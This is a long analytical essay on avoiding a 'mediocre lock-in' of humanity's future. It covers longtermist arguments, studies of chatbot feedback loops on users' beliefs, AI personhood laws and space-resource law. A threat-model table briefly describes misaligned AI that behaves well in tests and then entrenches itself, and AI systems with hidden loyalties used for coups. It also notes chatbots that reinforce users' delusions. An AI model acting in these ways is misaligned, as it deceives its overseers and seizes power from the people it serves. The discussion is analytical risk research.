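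MacAskill does not claim that people should always maximise the good by whatever means, and he says that obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. Viatopia, the intermediate society he wants to reach first, includes a very low existential risk. These limits matter because the multiplication alone does not rule out gambling with other people's lives. Calling a permanent human democracy mediocre ranks it below other futures but does not give anyone the right to overturn it.

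The dispute had widened by November, when Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

### Improving a middling future or gambling on a great one

The reader who compared society to a drifting ship made a milder criticism in April 2026, during a discussion week on the EA Forum that Toby Tremlett announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026). The reader asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's own account, they will probably miss, and suggested that it might be better to look for futures that are very good, fairly easy to reach and hard to lose.

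Moorhouse separated two versions of this worry. In one, the plan most likely to reach a great future might be worse on average than some other plan, for instance if it involves centralising power and hoping the ruler chooses well. Suppose such a plan has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 0.9 and otherwise leads to one worth 0.02. Its expected value is 0.108, so a plan that guarantees a future worth 0.2 is nearly twice as good on average, although it has no chance of a great future. Moorhouse found this fairly plausible, but replied that aiming for great futures is only a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, much like Maxipok, and that nobody should follow it where it fails to do that.

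The gamble could seem wrong even if it had the higher expected value. If the chance of a future worth 0.9 were 25 per cent, the gamble's expected value would be 0.24, higher than the guarantee's. Moorhouse was sympathetic to people who would still refuse it, since the plan with the highest expected value need not be the right one.

He hoped that the two approaches would usually recommend similar things, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader answered with an idea from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, that the best nearby society can lie in the opposite direction from the best society overall. Secure and popular institutions might greatly improve on today's but also prevent people from ever reaching anything better. In that case, people would have to choose between the two aims.

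### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people concerned with the long-term future work on grand challenges rather than on existential risk alone. A grand challenge is an event for which people's decisions could raise or lower the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. If that value is now 0.08, the threshold is a change of 0.00008. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 80.08 per cent would meet it, as would raising F from 0.1 to 0.1001.

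The Strong World Government qualifies easily, because accepting it would lower expected value by about 4 per cent. Other candidates are the legal status of digital minds, the institutions in place when AGI arrives and the division of space. In October 2026, Forethought published an article on whether the first group to reach outer space could lock everyone else out.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest changing both when people make irreversible decisions and what they decide. Governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or write treaties that expire unless members renew them. If a decision has to become permanent, MacAskill and Assadi want many groups to share power over it, and they want the institutions to be designed by humble, morally motivated people.

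Permanent losses of 5 per cent and 95 per cent both fall under the new category, so people can compare them on the same scale without arguing over which losses are drastic. But they still have to know whether an action will make the future better or worse. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century may have permanent effects but finds little evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. A space treaty signed now might prevent a land grab, or it might block a better treaty that superintelligent advisers would have helped to write. Longer lives might keep bad rulers in power, or they might give people time to learn from their mistakes.

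Maxipok faces this difficulty too. A reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that people who agree on reducing the risk from AI still disagree about whether to stop its development or continue in the hope of solving alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. They can at least agree that extinction would be a loss, whereas people debating the rights of digital minds may disagree about both what a law would do and whether the result would be an improvement.

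## Threat models, experiments and criteria for lock-in, 2025 to 2026

To prevent a mediocre lock-in, people have to recognise it while they can still change course. Researchers have only recently begun to list the ways a lock-in could start and to look for early signs in data. Much of their work concerns outcomes far worse than mediocrity.

### Seven pathways and a missing one

Formation Research, a small organisation that studies lock-in, has published a list of possible pathways to it. Lamerton (2026), in *Here Are The Pathways*, groups them under three threats: AI that escapes human control, authoritarian rule that AI makes stable, and a lasting concentration of power that may arise without anyone deliberately overthrowing the existing order. Lamerton calls the grouping somewhat arbitrary and expects real cases to combine several pathways.

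The list does not rank the pathways by how bad their results would be. The last column of the table adds a rough judgement of this. A future counts as terrible if it might be nearly as bad as extinction, or worse.

| Pathway | How it could become permanent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | A system behaves well during tests, then entrenches itself | Terrible |
| Coup with the help of AI | Someone hides a loyalty to themselves in a widely used system, seizes power and watches for dissent | Terrible under most plotters |
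| One state wins a great-power conflict | The winner imposes its order by force | Terrible or mediocre, depending on the winner |
| Democratic backsliding | Biased or manipulated information systems spoil public debate | Mediocre, or terrible if a dictator takes over |
| A few AI companies dominate the economy | Automation takes away most people's income and bargaining power | Mediocre if the owners share their wealth |
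| AI companies enter politics | Wealth buys rules that protect it | Mostly mediocre |
| Gradual disempowerment | People rely on AI until they can no longer influence their own institutions | Anything from comfortable mediocrity to extinction |

A reader objected that the chart left out the most important pathway short of extinction, in which people align an AI with the wrong values and it permanently keeps the world on a poor path. The result might be a good society that flourishes less than it could, or one where people live well but torture other sentient beings for mild convenience. The reader also found concentrated power a strange category, because a superintelligence with good values could hold all the power and do no harm, while several competing ones might torture simulated people to gain leverage over each other.

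In effect, the objection is that the list mixes causes with outcomes. A coup is an event that might lead to lock-in, whereas concentrated power is a condition that could follow from a coup, a war or ordinary competition, and could lead to a good or bad future.

Lamerton agreed with both of the reader's points and said the work focuses on the worst outcomes because they are easier to identify. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out many mediocre futures. For example, one proposed safeguard is to audit AI systems for secret loyalties. An audit might catch a system secretly loyal to a plotter, but it would pass one that openly and faithfully served the mistaken values of a decent majority.

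### A loop between chatbots and their users

In describing democratic backsliding, Lamerton mentions that AI systems increasingly carry the information people exchange. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined how this could lock in a population's beliefs without anyone intending it. Companies train language models on what people write and which answers they prefer. The models repeat this to their users, whose later writing and preferences go into the next round of training. Qiu, He and colleagues hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

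The formal model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. In each round, the people take noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their own measurements. People end up double-counting their own beliefs because they treat the AI as an independent source, although its opinion consists largely of theirs.

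Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. Confidence that starts with the AI reaches N − 1 people, who each discount it by λ₂, and then returns from all of them, discounted again by λ₁. One trip round the loop therefore multiplies it by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and everyone converges on the truth as new measurements arrive. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives only at a steady rate, so early beliefs outweigh whatever people learn later.

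With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 20 trips the echo is about 45 times as strong as at the start. The model ran 15 times at each of several settings. With a product of 0.9 the group approached the truth, and with 1.1 it settled on a wrong value every time.

"Wrong" here means only that the group never reaches exactly the right number. If 100 people's first measurements each miss by about 10 units in random directions, their average misses by about 1, so a group that locked in this average would be nearly right. Moral and political errors are more worrying because people in the same society often share them, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

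The threshold also depends on how trust changes as the group grows. The paper acknowledges that people tend to give each member of a large crowd less weight. If the AI does this too, and gives all its users a combined weight of 1, then (N − 1)λ₁ is 1 and lock-in occurs only if λ₂ is above 1, meaning people trust the AI more than themselves.

### Simulated citizens and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played members of the public. The copies began with opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Two of the four topics were whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring when she was ill. The same model played an expert, who read everyone's opinions and announced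 a combined view. The simulated citizens then revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the expert.

The researchers scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On all four topics, the group ended close to 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the group began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9. The pattern held in eight runs.

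Averaging the opinions would have left the group near 0.5, so something else must have pushed it towards one end. The model itself is a likely cause, since it played both the citizens and the expert, and any slight bias it had could have built up over 200 rounds. The citizens also received no new evidence, so the simulation could not show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from specific to general. They concentrated on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

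To measure diversity, they picked two concepts at random and found the smallest branch of the tree that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, diversity is

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T.

D is 1 if random pairs of concepts have nothing in common, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair fell within a branch of 1,000, D would be 1 − (log 1,000 / log 1,000,000), or 0.5.

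The study tested whether the diversity of users' messages declined overall, and whether the trend bent suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Other influences on how people use a chatbot usually change gradually, so a bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. The table gives the results for value-laden concepts on the main measure.

| Test | Result |
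|---|---|
| Trend in messages to GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Diversity rose |
| Trend after each of three version switches | Turned downwards every time |
| Effect of switches on individual heavy users | A fall, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

The results are less consistent on other measures. For one of the three switches, four of six measures showed no significant downturn, and one of those four pointed upwards. Among individual heavy users, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were significant. The six measures overlap and use much the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from six independent measures, which would all point downwards by chance only 1 time in 64.

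A drop in diversity after a switch to a new version would not prove that a feedback loop caused it. The new version might be better at certain tasks, so people might bring it those tasks more often. The authors say they are not certain why diversity dropped, and they call for randomised experiments.

Even proof of a feedback loop would be far from proof of permanent stagnation. People who ask a chatbot about fewer subjects may still discuss the others elsewhere. Diversity also falls when people learn something, as it did when astronomers stopped believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. A belief is locked in only if people cannot give it up when they have good reason to, and a year of chat logs is not enough evidence to establish that.

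### Later evidence for and against

No later study has repeated the whole analysis, but several bear on parts of it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during six months of 2024. Individuals hardly changed their habits, but the behaviour of users as a group changed noticeably, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. A trend in messages to a chatbot can therefore arise even if the chatbot has not changed its users.

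Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and much automated traffic. Qiu and colleagues had removed many of the automated messages, but the remaining users were still not typical. Researchers also cannot follow most of those users for long. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95 per cent of the people in a larger version of WildChat had only one conversation.

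These findings weaken the evidence for a general decline more than they weaken the evidence from version switches, because the mix of users normally changes slowly. But a well-publicised new version might attract different users all at once.

The most direct contrary result concerns models' writing rather than users'. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics and grouped some 70 million claims from the answers by meaning. They calculated the effective number of different claims, which is 4 if a model makes four claims equally often, but about 2.6 if it makes one of them 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each.

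By this measure, most families of models became more diverse between late 2022 and 2025, although the loop should have made them less so. But every model was less diverse than a modest sample of web pages from a Google search, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. On topics specific to one country, the models' knowledge matched English Wikipedia more closely than local-language Wikipedia. People who replace web searches with chatbots may therefore encounter a narrower range of claims, even as the chatbots improve.

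Studies of writing and brainstorming suggest that AI makes people's work slightly more alike. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, who combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect. The effect also depends on how people use the tool. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) analyzed student essays and found that changing the instructions to the same model was enough to make the essays more varied instead of less.

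The evidence is better for loops within a single conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) modelled how people and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs. People tended to cause sharp, immediate increases in delusion, and chatbots kept the delusion going, largely because their own earlier replies influenced their later ones. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment that tracked changes of opinion in both people and chatbots as they discussed controversial topics. It concludes that chatbots which adapt too readily to their users risk reinforcing those users' existing views.

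Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 140,000 chatbot sessions by 7,955 people and found that each person's way of phrasing requests formed quickly and then stayed much the same. This is path-dependence on a very small scale, in phrasing rather than values. Nobody has yet shown the larger loop, in which a model changes what people believe, its successor learns the changed beliefs, and a whole population loses the ability to correct them.

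### Assistants that learn who their users were

Qiu and colleagues worried about one model that influences everyone. Even a personal assistant that learns each user's values could hold people to values they would otherwise outgrow. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled this possibility in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a Google DeepMind study.

In their model, the values that suit society drift over time. People learn from their surroundings at a rate w. Each person's assistant keeps a picture of that person's values, which it updates at a rate λ, and draws the person back towards that picture with a strength α. If the surroundings change at a steady pace, a person ends up behind them by

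(1 + α/λ) / w

steps. With w at 0.05, someone without an assistant is 20 steps behind. At the authors' default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the lag is 40 steps. A stronger pull of 0.5 raises it to 120, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to 40. What matters is how strongly the assistant influences people compared with how quickly it notices that they have changed.

In another simulation, the values that suited society underwent a sudden, very large change. People recovered quickly when the pull was weak, but with a pull of 0.5 they were still badly adapted when the run ended 120 steps later. They kept using their assistants heavily because person and assistant still agreed with each other.

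The paper calls this value lock-in, but its equations describe a delay. If the surroundings stop changing, people always catch up eventually. With a pull of 0.5 and the other default settings, the remaining gap halves about every 90 steps, so the run ended not long after the first halving. A permanent effect would need something else, such as people ceasing to learn from the world at all.

"Utility" in the model also means fitting in with one's surroundings, not living well or doing right. The authors say that resisting society may sometimes be a moral necessity. An assistant that slowed its users' adjustment to a cruel regime would lower their utility in the model but might do a lot of good.

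### Values and institutions that hold each other in place

A society's values can be flawed and still suit its institutions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in the workshop paper *Position*, argue that values and institutions form a "joint equilibrium", in which each helps the other persist. Where officials take bribes and courts favour insiders, it makes sense to distrust strangers and rely on relatives. Once people see this behaviour as normal or even right, they help preserve the institutions that made it sensible.

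The paper cites studies of effects that long outlasted their causes as evidence that values have some force of their own. Descendants of the African populations that slave traders raided most heavily still report less trust in other people. Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have stronger civic life, despite centuries of changing governments.

A simple example shows how such a society can get stuck. Suppose trading with a stranger gains someone 4 if the stranger is honest and loses them 2 if not, while trading with a relative always gains 1. If a share x of strangers is honest, trading with one gains 4x − 2(1 − x) = 6x − 2 on average, which is more than 1 only if more than half of strangers are honest. If 30 per cent are, everybody sensibly trades only with relatives, and honest strangers have no chance to show that they can be trusted.

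Kazeev and Phan fear that AI trained on people's existing preferences would strengthen the cultural side of this equilibrium. Such AI could give fluent advice on getting a job through family connections, and persuasive arguments that this is fair. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting jobs through connections was common. They want developers to train AI to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and to let it adapt to local values only within those limits.

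The authors answer several objections. One is that majorities should decide which values AI has. They reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that companies' current methods mostly reflect the preferences of the people they pay to rate answers. Another is that the authors' limits are themselves Western. They reply that accuracy is judged against reality and competence by results, whichever culture first valued them.

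Their proposal would not be enough to fix the trading example. An accurate and competent adviser would tell each person to stick to trading with relatives, because that is the better choice for anyone acting alone. People would have to change together, which requires a way to coordinate as well as honest advice. The proposed limits also would not prevent a gentler kind of mediocre lock-in. A permanent common-sense utopia could be well informed, honest and law-abiding, and still treat its digital minds badly or waste most of its resources. The argument so far rests on history and theory, without measurements of how AI affects any actual society.

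### Is a society on track?

Laboratory measures such as diversity capture only a small part of what would make a society mediocre. A broader criterion is whether a society is on course for a near-best future, which comes from MacAskill's idea of viatopia in an essay Forethought published in January 2026.

MacAskill presents this as an alternative to two older approaches to progress. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have tended to find their designs dreadful. Others, including the philosopher Karl Popper, have preferred to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks solving problems one at a time will not be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems will come at once and people will have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

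MacAskill adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that rational people want whatever else they want, to describe what viatopia would involve. A society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. To help it choose its direction, a viatopia should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. He describes the list as provisional.

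Some items are easy to observe, such as wealth and the rules for amending a constitution. Checking whether better arguments win is much harder, because an observer has to know which arguments are better, and a mediocre society may be wrong about exactly that. Keeping many futures possible can also conflict with making the arrangements stable, and the list doesn't specify how much of each is enough.

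Even the observable items may be weak evidence that a society is on track. If one society in five is on track, and wealth, peace and free debate are all present in 90 per cent of those societies and 60 per cent of the others, seeing all three raises the chance that a society is on track only from 20 to 27 per cent. A sign present in 60 per cent of societies on track but only 10 per cent of the others would raise it to 60 per cent, although many societies on track would not show it. The useful signs are therefore those that a contented but stagnant society would probably lack.

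One possible sign that a society has avoided mediocre lock-in is a record of giving up popular and profitable practices after their defenders lost the argument. A permanent common-sense utopia might have wealth, peace and free speech, yet go for centuries without such a change. The lack of change would be ambiguous evidence, because a society that had got everything right would have nothing to give up. Nobody can work out from past cases how reliable any sign is, since no society has yet reached a near-best future.

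### What Anthropic asks of its model

AI companies already influence one of MacAskill's conditions, the quality of public debate. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, the company asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage people to think for themselves. Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and the company wants to avoid "a homogenization of views".

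This modest kind of pluralism protects people's ability to reach their own conclusions without treating all conclusions as equally good. Claude may disagree with experts and say that some things are false. It has to weigh many values, including political freedom, self-determination, the rule of law and the welfare of all sentient beings, in no fixed order.

Anthropic asks Claude to consider how reversible a harm would be, along with how likely it is and how many people it would affect. The company also says that humanity need not get everything right in the transition to powerful AI but must avoid irrecoverable mistakes. This guidance fits the case for keeping options open, but it is easier to apply to a bioweapon than to a mediocre future, because each of the many small choices that lead to such a future may look reversible when people make it.

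On the web page for *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. Researchers could measure whether Claude makes its users' opinions more alike, for instance by giving randomly chosen groups different assistants and comparing their views a year later.

### Laws that expire and claims that wait

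People who cannot tell whether a society is on track can still try to avoid making its mistakes permanent. Two of Forethought's proposals do this directly: agreements that lapse unless members renew them, and a temporary ban on claims to resources in space.

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, arguing that one generation has no right to bind the next. Madison replied that regular expiry would make property insecure and invite dangerous struggles over what should replace the expired laws.

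A law with an expiry clause lapses unless its supporters assemble a majority to renew it, whereas an ordinary law stays until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. The clause helps only if legislators are more likely to renew good laws than bad ones. Suppose they review laws every ten years, and renew good ones 98 per cent of the time and bad ones 70 per cent of the time. After a century, about 82 per cent of the good laws and 3 per cent of the bad ones survive. If legislators can't tell good laws from bad and renew both 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of each survive.

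Legislators can also remove a sunset clause. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set sixteen provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

Delay can also be unfair, because it favours whoever is growing faster. Suppose two countries are equally able to reach and use resources in space today, but one doubles its capacity every two years and the other every three. After a 12-year ban on claims, the first has 64 times its original capacity and the second 16 times. If each can then claim territory in proportion to its capacity, the first country gets 80 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it would have got at the start. The slower country would have done better to insist on an equal division before the ban.

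The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains a partial answer. Seven countries had already claimed parts of Antarctica, some of them overlapping. The treaty froze those claims, barred new ones, and provided that nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. A similar rule for space would deny the leader any legal reward for arriving early. However, the leader would keep its rockets and could still reach and claim territory first if the ban lapsed.

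If a treaty banning claims on a resource lapses into a free-for-all, the strongest party has a reason to block renewal. One alternative is to let the claims expire instead of the ban, by granting leases of perhaps 30 years rather than permanent ownership. The resource then returns to common control unless the lease is renewed. Leases would still fail if a tenant became too powerful to evict or used up the resource before the lease ended.

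### Should AI be able to have legal personhood?

Whether a law risks a mediocre lock-in depends on who can reverse it, how hard that would be, how long it will remain possible, and whether anyone would notice if the law were a mistake. Some American states have decided that AI cannot be a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties, as companies do. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws also exclude animals and features of the natural environment, and none has an expiry date. Legislators elsewhere have proposed similar laws, including a 2025 Ohio bill that would also have declared AI systems incapable of sentience.

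These laws are currently easy to reverse. Each state's legislature can repeal its own law by an ordinary vote, and in all three states citizens can propose laws by petition. Other states can still choose differently, so the country can compare results. If these laws wrong any AI systems, those systems cannot vote or petition to change them, and without legal personhood they cannot bring a case in their own name.

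The laws will probably become harder to repeal. Repealing them today would upset few people, because no one's livelihood depends on them. If AI systems later do most of the work in an economy, giving them rights could deprive their owners of enormous wealth. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about two-fifths of the government's annual spending. The owners of AI would have similar reasons to demand payment or block reform.

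Granting personhood too early might be even harder to undo. AI systems that owned property and could copy themselves might soon be too numerous and powerful for anyone to take their rights away. A mistaken bar on personhood is therefore probably easier to correct for now. States that bar AI personhood could also still forbid the mistreatment of AI, just as every American state punishes cruelty to animals even though animals are not legal persons.

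The rule would become harder to repeal gradually as more people came to depend on owning AI, and perhaps abruptly if governments built it into the AI systems that enforce their laws. The period in which repeal is easy has no set end date.

The error would also be easy to miss. Scientists have no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer, and a system's statements about its own feelings depend on how its developers trained it. Legislators could make the error easier to find by requiring a review of the evidence every few years. Declaring by law that AI can never be sentient would make it harder to find, because the law would settle a question that people still need to investigate.

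### Who may own what they mine in space?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, but leaves unclear whether a company may own what it digs up there. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own, use and sell the resources they extract. Under the law, this does not give the country sovereignty over the place the resources came from. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

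These laws are in force, but there has been little activity for them to govern. The Japanese company ispace, which had a licence to collect lunar soil and sell it to NASA, crashed its first lander on the Moon in 2023 and its second in 2025. A working group of the United Nations committee on outer space is due to finish recommended principles in 2027, but they would not be binding.

No country can end the practice by repealing its own law. If the United States stopped recognising such property, companies could register in Luxembourg. A common rule would need broad agreement, which an earlier attempt failed to win. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and provides for a future international body to manage them, but fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the leading space powers are not among them.

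For now, few companies would lose much under a new rule. They will have more to lose as they invest, and investors who relied on the old law may demand compensation. The ice in dark craters near the Moon's poles is also scarce and useful for making fuel, and a later law could not restore it once a company has used it.

Time may run out within decades for the best sites on the Moon. For other star systems, the deadline would be the first launch of spacecraft able to settle and defend them, which might come soon after very advanced AI. Present laws do not grant ownership of a whole asteroid, let alone a star, so they leave the ownership of distant galaxies open. They could still set a precedent if people who are used to letting extractors keep what they take apply that rule on a far larger scale.

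Countries would quickly notice some mistakes, such as a single company occupying all the best ice, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a familiar rule had given most of the reachable universe to people who would use it poorly. The owners would have valid legal title, and those who lost most might be people who never came to exist.
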